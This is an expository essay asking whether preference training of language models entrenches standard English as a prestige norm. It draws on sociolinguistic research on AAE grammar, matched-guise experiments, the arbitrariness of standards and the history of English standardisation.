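# Whether training on human preferences entrenches standard English as a prestige norm in language models

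## The claim and the five things that would have to be true

Standard English is the variety of English that schools teach and publishers print. Most linguists hold that it is no better than other varieties and owes its standing to the people who use and enforce it. Chatbots also write standard English by default, and their makers train them partly on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. This training may therefore give standard English the same standing in language models that schools and publishers have given it among people. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) argue in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that systems such as ChatGPT already reinforce a ranking of varieties with standard American English at the top. The claim about training is narrower, because it concerns why the systems do so.

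An example shows why the cause is hard to see. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, put one request for advice to a chatbot in two versions. In the first, the user buys theatre tickets for a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", reports that "the budget been canceled this month" and asks "Do y'all have any tips". This is African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. The second version is in Standard American English (SAE), the standard variety of the United States, and differs only in having *keeps*, *has been* and *you*. (A program made the AAE version by applying three rules to the standard text, so it is a laboratory specimen and no real user wrote it.)

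The chatbot was OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. It advised the AAE user to "schedule a private conversation where you can express your concerns about the budget", and the SAE user to "express your concerns to your sister honestly and kindly". Both replies are in standard English, and neither repeats *keep*, *been* or *y'all*.

The replies could be in standard English for several reasons. The model may have picked it up from the text it was first trained on, most of which is standard, or from the example answers its developers gave it. People comparing replies may have rewarded standard grammar. Or the training may have favored a polished tone in every reply, regardless of dialect. The replies look the same in all of these cases. Kou and colleagues point out that two models can answer everyone in standard English and still have learned different preferences.

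### Variety, register and error

A variety is any form of a language that a group shares, and the term implies no ranking. SAE, Singlish and Nigerian English are all varieties. Varieties differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. For example, McIntyre, in *Notes on African American Vernacular English*, contrasts AAE "He workin' in the fiel'" (he is working there now) with "He be workin' in the fiel'" (he works there regularly).

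A standard variety is the one that grammars and dictionaries codify and that schools, offices and publishers expect. Standard English has "I did it" where many other varieties of English have "I done it". Trudgill, in *Standard English*, says a variety becomes standard when a society selects it for certain purposes, codification gives it a publicly recognised form, and that form becomes stable. He estimates that about 12 to 15 per cent of the British population are native speakers of standard English, concentrated at the top of the social scale. Smith and colleagues disagree that it has native speakers. They consider it an abstraction that no real community speaks and that one can define only by contrast with the speech of marginalised groups. This dispute hardly affects an experiment that compares *keeps* with *keep*, but it matters more when one asks whose speech a judge of "good English"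 has in mind.

A prestige norm is a way of speaking or writing that people in a community rate highly, including many who do not use it. Someone who says "I done the accounts" at home but writes "I did the accounts" in a job application is following one. A stigmatised variety is one whose features many people hear as errors or signs of low status. In the United States, AAE "he good", for "he's good", gets that reaction, but the British spelling *colour* does not, although it also departs from SAE. The reaction reflects what sociolinguists call standard language ideology, the belief that one variety is the correct form of a language and the others are faulty versions of it.

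The workable test for a plain mistake is whether the writer's own community would also reject the form. Pullum (1997), in *Attacks On Ebonics Overlook The Facts Of Language*, explains that an AAE speaker can leave out *is* only in the present tense, and only when the verb carries no stress, negation or habitual meaning. The verb is always stressed at the end of a phrase, so it has to stay in "Couldn't nobody say what color he is", and "what color he" is a mistake in AAE just as it is in SAE. A typing slip such as *teh* is a mistake in every variety, so no variety loses anything if a chatbot never writes it. A reader who marks down both *teh* and "he good" as carelessness is applying standard language ideology.

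The harder distinction is between variety and register, which is how formal or casual a piece of language is. (Trudgill calls this "style" and keeps "register" for the vocabulary of a subject.) Every variety has a range of registers. Trudgill's examples include a casual sentence in Standard English, "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip", and a fairly formal one in a non-standard dialect, "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey", where only the verb form *were* departs from the standard. AAE has formal registers too, a point Language Jones' *What's in a name?* credits to the linguist Arthur Spears.

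Stubbs (1986) did not separate dialect from style so cleanly, and held that the two kinds of variation overlap in standard English. This seems right as a description of how people use it, and Trudgill himself grants that by social convention the standard dominates formal occasions. Because of this overlap, if readers or models treat a casual AAE message differently from a formal SAE one, an experimenter cannot tell whether the dialect or the casual style caused the difference. The remedy is to add a third version in casual standard English. Kou and colleagues included one, along with a formal standard version.

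### How preference training works

Training begins with a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web. A base model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator, and finished by explaining what kind of year 2009 was. A fully trained model, Tülu 3 405B, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

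The first step from one to the other is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers show the model example requests with good replies and train it to reproduce those replies piece by piece, so it learns to write in whatever variety of English the replies use.

Preference training comes next. The model produces two or more replies to the same request, and a rater picks the best one or ranks them all. Developers commonly use these choices in one of two ways. In the older one, they train a separate reward model to give higher scores to the replies raters preferred. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring text more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preferred and rejected replies. Many recent systems then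 go through more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward does not depend on anyone's taste.

There are two reasons to suspect preference training. First, Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and a liking for standard grammar would fit that description well. Second, a rater's choice applies to the whole reply. Suppose a rater picks the reply with the sounder advice, and it also has the more standard grammar. The training data record only that the rater picked this reply. If standard grammar and good advice go together often enough, training can reward the grammar even if no rater cared about it.

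The raters have usually been a small and particular group. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the three-step recipe, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They trained the reward model on some 33,000 requests, mostly in English. They acknowledged that the result matched the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not human values in general. Kirk, Bean and colleagues surveyed 95 articles and found that nearly all the work on large models relied on crowdworkers (*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, 2023). They add that researchers shape the feedback even when they rate nothing, because they write the guidelines.

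AI judges now often stand in for these people, which puts the "human preferences" used in training at least one step further from actual humans. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model, the "gold-standard judge", supplied all the preference labels for the around 164,000 examples used to train other judges. According to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026), even the best AI judges deviate systematically from human judgements. An AI judge is a trained language model, so a leaning towards standard English in its labels could come from its own training text or from the raters of an earlier model.

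### Five links

The full claim is that preference training entrenches standard English as a prestige norm in language models. Entrenchment means that the norm becomes stronger than it was before training, applies to everyone, and then holds itself in place. For that to happen, five things have to be true together:

1. The norm is arbitrary, in the sense that another variety could have filled the role equally well.
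2. Raters apply the norm when they choose between replies.
3. The reward signal carries the norm from the raters to the model.
4. Training makes the norm stronger than it was in the starting model.
5. Users take the norm up, so that it holds itself in place.

Each of these can fail on its own, and each failure leaves a different and weaker claim standing.

The arbitrariness condition would fail if standard English communicated more clearly than other varieties. Testing this would require two texts with the same content that differ only in variety, and readers equally practised in both varieties. If those readers understood the standard version faster or with fewer mistakes, raters who favour it would be favouring clarity. Such readers are hard to find, because most people who read English have read far more of the standard than of any other variety, and an experiment that ignored this difference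 would measure their schooling.

An experiment could give raters two replies to the AAE request above, identical except that one has "who keep dragging you" and the other "who keeps dragging you". If raters choose each about half the time, or choose whichever matches the user, they are not applying the norm, and the standard replies have some other source. If they reject a casual standard reply just as often as the AAE one, they are applying a norm about formality. Raters may also seldom face the choice, because they cannot prefer a reply for its variety when both candidates are in standard English. Kou and colleagues detected dialect features in fewer than one per cent of the requests in the preference data they examined.

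The raters' preference has to carry over into the training signal. This condition fails if the reward model gives matched replies the same score, or if a gap in scores disappears once the replies are equally long and equally casual. DPO produces no separate scores, so an investigator has to look at how training changes the model's probability of writing each of two matched replies. The link can also fail if the gap comes from the reward model rather than the raters. Developers usually build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model, as Lambert notes, and it may inherit a leaning towards standard English. The gap would then appear even if the raters had shown no preference, and new raters or new instructions to raters might not remove it.

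Testing the fourth link requires measurements before and after preference training. A base model trained mostly on standard text will write mostly standard text before raters are involved, so a standard reply from the finished chatbot proves little. It would count against the link if the preference-trained model's replies were no more standard than those of the SFT model it started from, and if it were no more likely to favour standard replies. Comparing only the base model with the finished one would attribute any effects of SFT to preference training. This is a real risk, because *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that disadvantages for dialect enter at every stage of the pipeline. Kou and colleagues therefore compared successive published stages of ten open models. If preference training added nothing, it would still pass on the existing norm, but a developer who wanted to change that norm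 would have to begin with the training text or the example replies.

The last link concerns how people respond to chatbots, so evidence about model output cannot settle it. Smith and colleagues rely on linguistic theory and studies of what models write, which are better evidence about the replies than about what users do after reading them. Evidence against this link would include finding that regular users write as they did before, or that they borrow the chatbot's English for letters to the bank but think no less of their own variety. A self-sustaining norm also requires these changes in users to affect the next model, either through their writing, as training text, or through their taste, as ratings. Otherwise chatbots would just have a house style, much as a newspaper does. That style might still serve some of their users badly, but its survival would depend on developers continuing to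 train for it.

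## Testing whether a standard of correctness is arbitrary

If standard English were better than other varieties, a chatbot trained to prefer it would have learned something true about good writing. Whether it is better is part of an older question about why people rate some varieties above others. In the 1970s the social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues proposed two answers. Under the inherent value hypothesis, some varieties are more pleasing in themselves, and listeners respond to that quality. Under the imposed norm hypothesis, listeners have learned which groups have high status, and they rate a variety highly because those groups use it. Hilton, Gooskens and colleagues (2021), in *Is Swedish more beautiful than Danish?*, describe the imposed norm hypothesis as the widely accepted one.

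The two hypotheses predict different judgments from a listener who has never heard the variety before. That listener should still hear the quality if it is in the variety itself, but would have no basis for ranking the variety if the ranking is learned.

### One speaker in two guises

Researchers first needed a way to measure reactions to a language variety separately from reactions to a person's voice. In 1960, the Montreal psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues devised the matched guise technique, in which one person speaks in two varieties and listeners think they are hearing two people.

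Soukup quotes the original procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. The team translated a two-and-a-half-minute passage of French philosophical prose into English. Four bilingual men each recorded both versions, and two other men each recorded one version as fillers. Students then heard the ten recordings in alternating languages, with each bilingual speaker's two readings as far apart as possible.

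The students, some English Canadian and some French Canadian, rated every voice on traits such as intelligence and dependability. They used six-point scales from "very little" to "very much", according to Preston's *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (1963). The team then subtracted each man's French score from his English score. If a listener rated a man 5 for intelligence in English and 2 in French, the difference was +3. Since the man and the message were the same, the difference should reflect the language.

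Both groups rated the English guises more favourably. For the English Canadians this could have been loyalty to their own language, but the French Canadians were rating men lower for speaking French. They even rated the French guises lower than the English Canadians did, as Nemestothy, Kogan and Reiterer (2025) note in *The phoenix of phonaesthetics*, a review of research on the beauty of speech sounds.

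Preston found several flaws in the design. All the English guises were middle class, but one man's French was a lower-class rural variety, so the comparison partly mixed language with class. Three of the men spoke Canadian French and the fourth Parisian French. All the French Canadian listeners were male, and one of the people who introduced the study to them had a noticeable English accent.

Preston's own version used eight educated bilinguals, four men and four women, and 172 students who rated them on 18 traits. Half the speakers used Canadian French and half the French of France. French Canadians generally rated the European French guises above the matched English ones and the Canadian French guises below them, although the women among them tended to prefer male Canadian French guises to male English ones. Preston also found almost twice as many significant differences between individual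 speakers as between guises, so researchers who use only one or two speakers can easily mistake reactions to a voice for reactions to a language.

Soukup doubts that listeners must be unaware that they are hearing one speaker twice. She piloted a study in Oman on the nephew of her bilingual speaker, without telling him whose voice he would hear. He recognised his aunt and still rated her as much less educated, though a little more likeable, when she spoke the minority language Baluchi instead of Arabic. One listener is weak evidence, but Nemestothy and colleagues report that experiments which openly present one speaker in two guises also bring out language attitudes. This makes it more plausible that people comparing two chatbot replies could react to the variety of English in each, even when they know that one model wrote both.

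This evidence fits both hypotheses. The Montreal students had lived among English and French speakers all their lives, so they could have been responding to the sound of the languages or to the social status of the people who spoke them.

### Listeners who have not learned the norm

Giles, Bourhis and colleagues (1974), in *The imposed norm hypothesis*, played Greek speech to British listeners who knew no Greek and had not learned which Greek accents carry prestige. Some of the speech was in an Athenian accent, which has high status in Greece, and some was in a Cretan accent, which has lower status. The listeners did not rate the two differently. The researchers concluded that a standard variety owes its prestige to historical and cultural norms, not to linguistic or aesthetic superiority.

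The imposed norm hypothesis predicts this null result, but the result comes from only one pair of accents. The listeners might have missed a small difference, or might have heard one between another pair. Later work has found cases in which people with no knowledge of a language do hear a difference.

Hilton and colleagues cite two studies of whether outsiders can detect a speaker's status. In a 1982 study, American listeners with no exposure to Arabic identified the social class of Arabic speakers well above chance. In 2014, students in Barcelona judged the education of 54 speakers of Wolof, a language of Senegal, and were right 63.7 per cent of the time, against 62.5 per cent for students in Senegal. But detecting status is different from liking a variety, and the listeners may have responded to the speakers' delivery rather than their dialect. The Wolof study suggests fluency and vocal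 intensity as possible signs of prestige in any culture. If educated people speak more confidently into a microphone, a stranger could identify them from that alone.

Hilton and colleagues removed that possibility by using one speaker, a young woman who had grown up with both Danish and Swedish. They played recordings of her reading six sentences from a children's book, mixed with other recordings, to 141 students in central China. None of the students recognised either language. They rated her on seven five-point scales, such as *stupid* to *smart* and *poor* to *rich*, which the researchers combined into one score. She scored 0.6 standard deviations higher in Swedish than in Danish. Scandinavians also tend to judge Danish more harshly than Swedish. The usual explanation has been Sweden's standing in the region, but that could not have influenced students who didn't recognise the languages.

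The researchers suspected that intonation caused the gap, because her pitch varied more in Swedish. When they flattened all the recordings to a single pitch and played them to 316 new listeners, the gap disappeared.

This is the best evidence here that a preference can exist without a learned norm. However, it involves only one speaker, and Hilton and colleagues do not claim that Swedish is universally pleasing. The students' own language, Mandarin, uses pitch to distinguish words, so livelier pitch may have sounded more familiar to them. The flattened speech also sounded unnatural, which may have made it harder to judge.

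A much larger study suggests that any such effects are small. *Do some languages sound more beautiful than others?* (Anikin, Aseyev and Erben Johansson, 2023) used 2,125 recordings of 228 languages, with five to eleven speakers for each. The researchers asked 820 native speakers of English, Chinese or Semitic languages how much they liked the recordings. Listeners strongly preferred languages they thought they recognised, even when they had misidentified them. After the researchers adjusted for familiarity and for the speakers' voices, the languages' average scores stayed within 2 per cent of the mean. The three groups of listeners agreed only weakly about which languages sounded better. According to Big Think, Tok Pisin, a creole of Papua New Guinea related to English, scored highest and Chechen scored lowest, but neither was statistically distinguishable from the rest.

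Invented languages give the inherent value hypothesis some further support. Nemestothy and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners found Klingon unpleasant and aggressive and Tolkien's Elvish languages pleasant and peaceful, as their inventors had intended. However, listeners liked Orkish more than expected, and they rated languages with more non-German sounds as less pleasant. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of the apparent harshness. The reviewers treat the two hypotheses as complementary, which is a fair reading of the evidence on whole languages.

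A small general liking for lively pitch does not show that standard varieties are standard because they sound better. Danish and Swedish are both standard languages, and the liking would favour any variety with lively pitch. Within Britain, the ranking of accents follows social geography. According to Hilton and colleagues, English listeners put Received Pronunciation, the accent of the BBC, at the top, regional accents in the middle and urban accents at the bottom. Kaplan notes in *Most beautiful language is French* that Americans who label dialect areas on a map use words for speech, such as *drawl* and *twang*, but also words for people, such as *hillbilly*, *surfer* and *Ivy League*.

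### Whether the stigmatised forms follow rules

A written reply has no accent, so for a chatbot the question is mostly about grammar. The Greek test cannot settle that question, because people who know no English can have an opinion about how it sounds but not about whether to use *keep* or *keeps*. Linguists have instead examined whether stigmatised forms follow rules and whether a sentence loses any meaning when it uses them.

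William Labov made the classic argument against the view, held by many American teachers, that nonstandard English is illogical and that teaching children the standard also teaches them to think logically. He published it in *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969) and retold it for a general audience in *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence* (1972). His main target was a preschool programme whose designer, Carl Bereiter, had decided to treat four-year-old Black children "as if the children had no language at all". Bereiter's evidence included their use of sentences such as "They mine".

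Labov showed that "They mine" follows a rule that speakers of standard English also follow, usually without knowing it. They can shorten "They are mine" to "They're mine", but not "That's what they are" to "That's what they're". AAE speakers can also drop the remaining consonant, but only where standard English allows the contraction. So "They mine" is grammatical in AAE, but "That's what they" is not. The verb in Pullum's example, "what color he is", has to stay for the same reason. Russian, Hungarian and Arabic also join a subject to its description without a verb in the present tense, so "They mine" loses no meaning by omitting it.

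The rule governs where speakers may drop the verb, but they do not always drop it. *Rappin on the Copula Coffin* (Rickford 1991) analyses the full, contracted and missing forms as three variants that speakers alternate between. The people most immersed in AAE are the most consistent about dropping the verb, which one would not expect if dropping it were carelessness. In *The linguistic consequences of being a lame*, Labov reports that core members of Black adolescent peer groups dropped *is* most regularly or frequently, while more isolated members of the community followed the group's rules less consistently.

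In AAE, as in many other varieties, the negative words in a clause agree with one another and count as one negative, so "He don't know nobody" means that he knows nobody. The usual complaint that two negatives make a positive assumes that each negative word reverses the meaning, as a minus sign does in arithmetic. Standard Spanish follows the same rule as AAE. The correct way to say "he doesn't know anybody" is *no conoce a nadie*, literally "he doesn't know nobody". Labov asked Harlem youngsters aged 10 to 16 to put "He don't know nobody" and similar sentences into classroom English. According to the extract in New Learning Online's *Labov on African-American English Vernacular*, they often corrected words such as *man* and *guys*, but seldom noticed the double negative.

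AAE uses habitual *be* to distinguish "she be late", which describes a habit, from "she late", which describes one occasion. The standard "she's late" can mean either, so a speaker who wants to be clear has to add a word such as *usually*. This does not make AAE better overall, because every variety marks some distinctions and leaves others to context. By contrast, the *-s* on *keeps* in "my sister, who keeps dragging me" only repeats information that *sister* already gives.

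Labov also wanted to show that speakers can make abstract arguments in AAE. He quotes Larry, a fifteen-year-old from Harlem, who argues that nobody knows there is a God, so there is no heaven, so "you ain't goin' to no heaven". When the interviewer objects that without a heaven there could be no hell, Larry replies that this is hell, right here. Labov contrasts him with Charles M., a college-educated Black man who sounds more impressive but uses a hundred words to say that he believes in witchcraft.

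Larry makes one faulty inference, as Labov admits, when he moves from nobody knowing that God exists to God not existing. Labov also chose the two speakers he compares, and he offers no systematic figures. One example is enough to refute the claim that AAE cannot express a hypothetical argument, but the comparison cannot support his broader remark that working-class speakers are in many ways more effective reasoners than many middle-class ones.

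### What "arbitrary" means

In *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, Milroy explains why a standard's choice between forms is arbitrary. To standardise a language is to make it uniform, so where it has two forms for one job, such as *you were* and *you was*, the standard admits only one. Either form would make the language equally uniform. "I saw it" is correct and "I seen it" is wrong solely because the standard has *saw*, and if it had *seen* the verdicts would be reversed. In spelling, for example, people now regard *soap* as right and *sope* as wrong, but Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary accepted both.

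An arbitrary norm, then, is one whose place another form could have filled equally well. It can still be useful to have one. Drivers gain a great deal from all keeping to the same side of the road, though left and right would serve equally well. Nor does arbitrary mean random. Milroy holds that prestige belongs to speakers before it belongs to forms, and that people tend to confer it on the usage they associate with the higher social classes. (How schools and dictionaries then spread the chosen form is a separate matter.)

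The comparison with driving understates how unequally a language standard can affect people. Driving on the left is about equally easy for every driver, but a language standard is easier for people who grew up speaking something close to it. Suppose that everyone gains 1 from sharing a variety with strangers, and that people whose own variety becomes the shared one gain another 1 because they have less to learn. Both groups are better off than they would be without a standard, but one group gets 2 and the other gets 1. Game theorists call this a coordination problem with conflicting interests. The choice of standard can be linguistically arbitrary and still matter a great deal to the people who have to adapt. People may also think someone stupid for speaking a nonstandard variety, whereas drivers do not normally judge foreigners that way for coming from a country that drives on the other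 side.

Under this definition, we can test whether a feature of the standard is arbitrary by swapping the two forms and asking what would be lost. If the standard had *keep* where it now has *keeps*, readers would lose nothing once they were used to it, but replacing a precise medical term with a vague one would lose precision under any standard. We have to test each feature separately because a variety has too many features to be arbitrary or not as a whole.

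### The case that standards have real merits

A defender of standard English can accept all of this about *keeps* and still argue that raters are right to prefer the standard because it is useful. Whatever its origins, the standard now has vocabulary for contract law and thermodynamics, dictionaries, and far more readers than any local dialect.

Linguists concede much of this. Milroy calls the availability of a standard "highly functional in human affairs". He writes that far more people understand a standard variety than a local dialect, and that uniformity is particularly desirable in legal, commercial and official documents, which need to be clear and unambiguous. Labov grants that schoolchildren may benefit from precise spelling, a richer Latinate vocabulary and practice in stating what words mean. He also reports that linguists want everyone to have the right to learn the standard.

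The University of Michigan Linguistics Department's *Statement about Standard Language Ideology and Equity among Languages* (2021) goes further than Milroy or Labov. It rejects the idea of a standard that everyone should adopt, and maintains that "no way of using language is better or worse than others". This is well supported as a claim about the grammars of different varieties, but hard to believe about particular uses of language, because a contract that leaves the payment date unclear is worse than one that states it. Labov plainly thinks that Larry put his case better than Charles M. did. The defender's argument therefore deserves a point-by-point answer.

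The argument that standard English is better because of its vocabulary is the easiest to answer, because technical words do not depend on standard grammar. Trudgill's example is "There was two eskers what we saw in them U-shaped valleys", which combines non-standard grammar with the technical vocabulary of physical geography. (An esker is a ridge left by a glacier.) The standard acquired most of its specialised vocabulary because people used it in courts and laboratories, and another variety used there for as long would have acquired one too. Someone who needs a contract drafted today still needs the existing legal vocabulary, but a rater can reward the right technical term without also rewarding standard grammar such as *there were*.

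Clarity is harder to judge because it depends on the reader as well as the text. If a tenant writes to a landlord that "the pipe be leaking", another AAE speaker would clearly understand that the fault recurs. A landlord who does not know the form may inspect the pipe once, find it dry and close the complaint. The standard "the pipe keeps leaking" would have prevented that, which is a real advantage, but it exists because AAE speakers learn the standard at school while other Americans seldom study AAE. Standard grammar also doesn't guarantee clarity. Labov observes that middle-class students complicate their sentences until their instructors despair of getting them to write more simply.

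Wide intelligibility is the strongest of the three points. It justifies having some common variety, and since hundreds of millions of people have already learned standard English, it also justifies keeping it for many purposes. But comprehension and attitude are hard to separate. Danes understand spoken Swedish better than Swedes understand Danish, and Hilton and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether poor understanding causes the Swedes' less favourable attitudes or those attitudes hinder understanding. They also cite a 2016 experiment in which background noise made listeners rate speech more negatively, probably because it was harder to process. Similarly, a rater with no belief about correct English might mark down an AAE reply because it takes more effort to read. Repeated exposure to AAE might reduce that penalty, but it would not necessarily change a belief that AAE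 is wrong.

How much weight intelligibility deserves also depends on who will read the text. It is a good reason to use standard English in a public notice or the letter to the landlord, but a much weaker one in a private reply to someone who has just written "who keep dragging me to the movies", because the only reader already uses the form. If raters reject *keep* even there, it is probably not because they want the text to be widely understood.

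## Recognising the steps by which a prestige variety becomes "correct"

If *keep* would have worked as well as *keeps*, then *keeps* became correct for some reason other than merit. In *Dialect, Language, Nation*, the linguist Einar Haugen (1966) divided the process by which a variety becomes standard into four steps: a community settles on one variety as its model (selection), writers set down its forms in grammars and dictionaries (codification), people extend it to new uses such as law and science (elaboration), and the community comes to accept it as the norm (acceptance).

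English went through all four steps, although they overlapped. Spelling and grammar went through them first, followed by pronunciation. This produced Received Pronunciation (RP), the accent that English listeners rank highest.

### From London speech to correct English

For more than three centuries after the Norman Conquest of 1066, powerful people in England spoke French, and no variety of English had much prestige. Ježek (2021), in *The rise of a standard*, points to Chaucer's *Reeve's Tale*, in which two clever students with northern accents outwit a miller with a southern one. An audience with later prejudices would have expected the opposite.

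London then became the centre of politics, trade and culture. When William Caxton set up his printing press there in 1476, he found many competing regional spellings and no authority to consult. He and later printers gradually established a common spelling. By 1589 George Puttenham could advise poets to use the speech of the court, of London and of "the shires lying about London within lx myles" (60 miles). He thought people elsewhere lived too far away to pick up the best speech, not that they were ignorant.

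Nobody had set out to choose a national standard. *Dialect, language, nation* (Joseph, Rutten and Vosters, 2020), a review of Haugen's model, distinguishes such "circumstantial" standardisation from the "engineered" kind. In one engineered case, the Dutch state adopted an official spelling and grammar for its schools around 1800. A comparison of texts from before and after shows that the spelling rules were fairly successful.

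Haugen observed that selecting a variety as the standard gives its speakers "a headstart in the race for power and position", and that an existing elite's variety will almost inevitably prevail. Milroy adds that the speakers who benefit are seldom at the very top of society. The upper classes of Boston and New York, for example, had no effect on the standard accent of American broadcasting. The people whose usage becomes standard tend to be those who communicate widely for a living, such as lawyers, journalists and business people.

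The codification of English sped up in the eighteenth century. In 1712 Jonathan Swift complained to the head of the government that the language was "extremely imperfect", and he wanted a group of people to fix it for ever. England never set up an academy to do this, largely because the idea reminded people of French "tyranny", according to Haugen. Private authors codified the language instead, and sold their work to a rising middle class that was anxious about its speech.

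Samuel Johnson promised in 1747 that his dictionary would fix pronunciation. By the time it appeared in 1755, he had largely given up, and compared the attempt to lashing the wind. Thomas Sheridan was more confident, and in 1761 he proposed a dictionary that would mark the true pronunciation of every word. He wrote that every dialect except the court's had "some degree of disgrace annexed to" it. Sheridan treated a provincial accent as a social failing, whereas Puttenham had regarded it as an accident of geography. Sheridan believed he was helping, because anyone could learn the right accent from a book.

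The most successful of these books was John Walker's *Critical Pronouncing Dictionary* of 1791, which had gone through more than 100 reprints by 1904. Where two pronunciations competed, Walker usually picked the one that later prevailed. Ježek credits this mostly to Walker's ability to notice which pronunciations were already spreading, so the dictionary's sales do not prove that it changed how people spoke. Grammar books of the period had limited influence. Double negatives gradually disappeared from public language, but people kept using them in local speech. A norm can even emerge without a rulebook. Joseph and colleagues cite research by Raymond Hickey on standard Irish and Scottish English, whose speakers settled on shared forms by unspoken agreement.

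Elaboration had begun much earlier, when English took over functions from French. Henry V, who came to the throne in 1413, was the first king since the Conquest to communicate easily in English. According to Haugen, a developing language is typically used first for comic and folk writing, then for poetry, stories and serious explanatory prose, and finally for science and government.

This step also affects what people think of a variety. Grondelaers and Kristiansen, in *On the need to access deep evaluations when searching for the motor*, argue that people's feelings about varieties depend on where they encounter them. A pupil who has only read about chemistry in standard English may well conclude that other varieties are unsuited to the subject, even though nobody has tried using them for it.

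Acceptance was the last step for Received Pronunciation (RP). Agha (2003) writes in *The social life of cultural value* that English had no widely recognised standard pronunciation in the seventeenth century. By the end of the nineteenth, people widely regarded RP as a requirement for senior posts in government and the military. Yet according to estimates from the 1980s and 1990s, no more than 3 per cent of Britons fully commanded it, and most people know it only from hearing others speak it.

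People can therefore accept a standard without adopting it. Coupland and Kristiansen, in *SLICE*, separate acceptance, which concerns attitudes, from diffusion, which concerns use. RP gained wide acceptance but very little diffusion. When the BBC put presenters with marked regional accents on the air, listeners sent complaints and sacks of hate mail. So few people in the country spoke RP that many of those listeners probably did not speak it themselves.

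Haugen argued that people accept a standard, despite the time and effort of learning it, if it brings them power, position or membership of a nation. Where social status depends on other things, most people may not adopt the standard for centuries. In *Acceptance*, a study of French, Lodge finds the distinction between selection and acceptance useful for exposition but "rather artificial". The English case supports that criticism, because London speech became the model only after influential people had come to defer to it.

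### How people forget where the standard came from

Rewards explain why an ambitious person would learn standard English, but not why that person would also believe "I seen it" is wrong. Coupland and Kristiansen report the criticism that Haugen's model does little to explain such beliefs. James and Lesley Milroy addressed them in *Authority in Language* (1985) by treating standardisation as an ideology. In their account, a standard language is "an idea in the mind", a set of abstract norms that actual usage never fully matches, so anyone's speech can be corrected.

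In such a culture, people take the rules to be facts about the language rather than about society. Someone asked why "I seen it" is wrong may answer that *seen* is a participle and cannot be used as a past tense. Milroy calls this a rationalisation after the fact, because only the standard has that restriction. The explanation sounds like grammar but omits the people whose usage became the rule.

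Scholars helped to hide the standard's origin. In the 1920s H. C. Wyld, a historian of English, built his account of the language around the standard and dismissed city dialects as vulgar attempts to imitate it. On that view, a working-class Londoner spoke a bad copy of the right variety rather than a variety with its own history. In 1925 a school inspector wrote that London pupils "can make noises, but they cannot speak".

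The name "Received Pronunciation" (RP) has a similar effect. Agha points out that it implies some group has approved the accent but does not identify the group. People also value RP because it conceals where a speaker comes from. Puttenham had located the best speech within 60 miles of London, but RP, its successor, seemed to come from nowhere in particular. Fabricius and Mortensen, however, find signs that people increasingly associate RP with the south of England.

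American beliefs follow the same pattern. In *The standard language myth*, the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green discusses a survey in which Dennis Preston asked 76 white students from southern Indiana to rank the 50 states, New York City and Washington DC by how correctly people there speak English. The students ranked their own region highly and Mississippi last, and they agreed most about Mississippi. Lippi-Green argues that Americans regard Midwestern speech as neutral and hear "accents" in the South and New York City. People believe that a Mississippian has an accent and an Ohioan does not, even if the two have the same education and make the same point.

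### Schools, editors, dictionaries and employers

Beliefs of this kind would fade if nobody passed them on, so the Milroys added maintenance, the continuing work of upholding the standard, to Haugen's steps.

Schools do much to make the standard seem "correct", because they teach children to read and write in it. Learning to write and learning the standard then feel like the same thing. Milroy notes that people say children go to school to "learn English", even though the children have spoken it for years. Editors and printers make published writing nearly uniform, so readers rarely see another variety used for serious purposes.

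Dictionary makers who set out to record usage still have to choose whose usage to record. Lippi-Green examined the tenth edition of *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary* (1993), which defines standard English partly by the usage of "the educated". Its pronunciation editor listened to broadcast interviews, news and talk shows, and the preface lists politicians, professors, doctors and journalists among the speakers consulted. The editors said that they included every pronunciation educated speakers use, but Lippi-Green found few entries with three or more pronunciations. She concludes that their idea of an educated speaker must have been very narrow. As she allows, a dictionary probably has to take some group as its model, but the choice still ranks social groups.

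The norm affects who gets hired. Milroy observes that people still consider it acceptable to reject someone openly for non-standard language, though no longer for ethnicity or class. Employers can defend the practice on the grounds that anyone could have learned the correct forms. But speakers of non-standard varieties often belong to ethnic minorities or lower social classes, so the practice still disadvantages the same groups.

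### Why people keep using a variety they rate low

People often accept the standard without switching to it. Labov defined a speech community by the norms its members share rather than the forms they use. An apprentice and a lawyer may both regard "I done it" as bad English, although only the apprentice says it.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu compared this situation to a market. As Coupland and Kristiansen summarise his work, prestigious speech is a kind of capital that people can exchange for jobs and money. Those who lack it feel ashamed and try to acquire it, but people who grew up with it keep their advantage. RP speakers, for example, use a long *ah* in *pass*, *glass* and *grass*, but a short *a* in *gas*, *lass* and *crass*. A learner who applies the long vowel consistently will say "gahs" and reveal that the accent is new.

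The difficulty of switching to standard English cannot fully explain why people keep using non-standard forms, because some people exaggerate how non-standard their speech is. In a study of Norwich published in 1972, Trudgill asked people which pronunciations they used and compared their answers with recordings. Many men claimed to use local forms more often than they did. Trudgill attributed this to covert prestige, the value people attach to non-standard speech without openly acknowledging it. An apprentice who condemns "I done it" in an interview may still want to sound like his friends.

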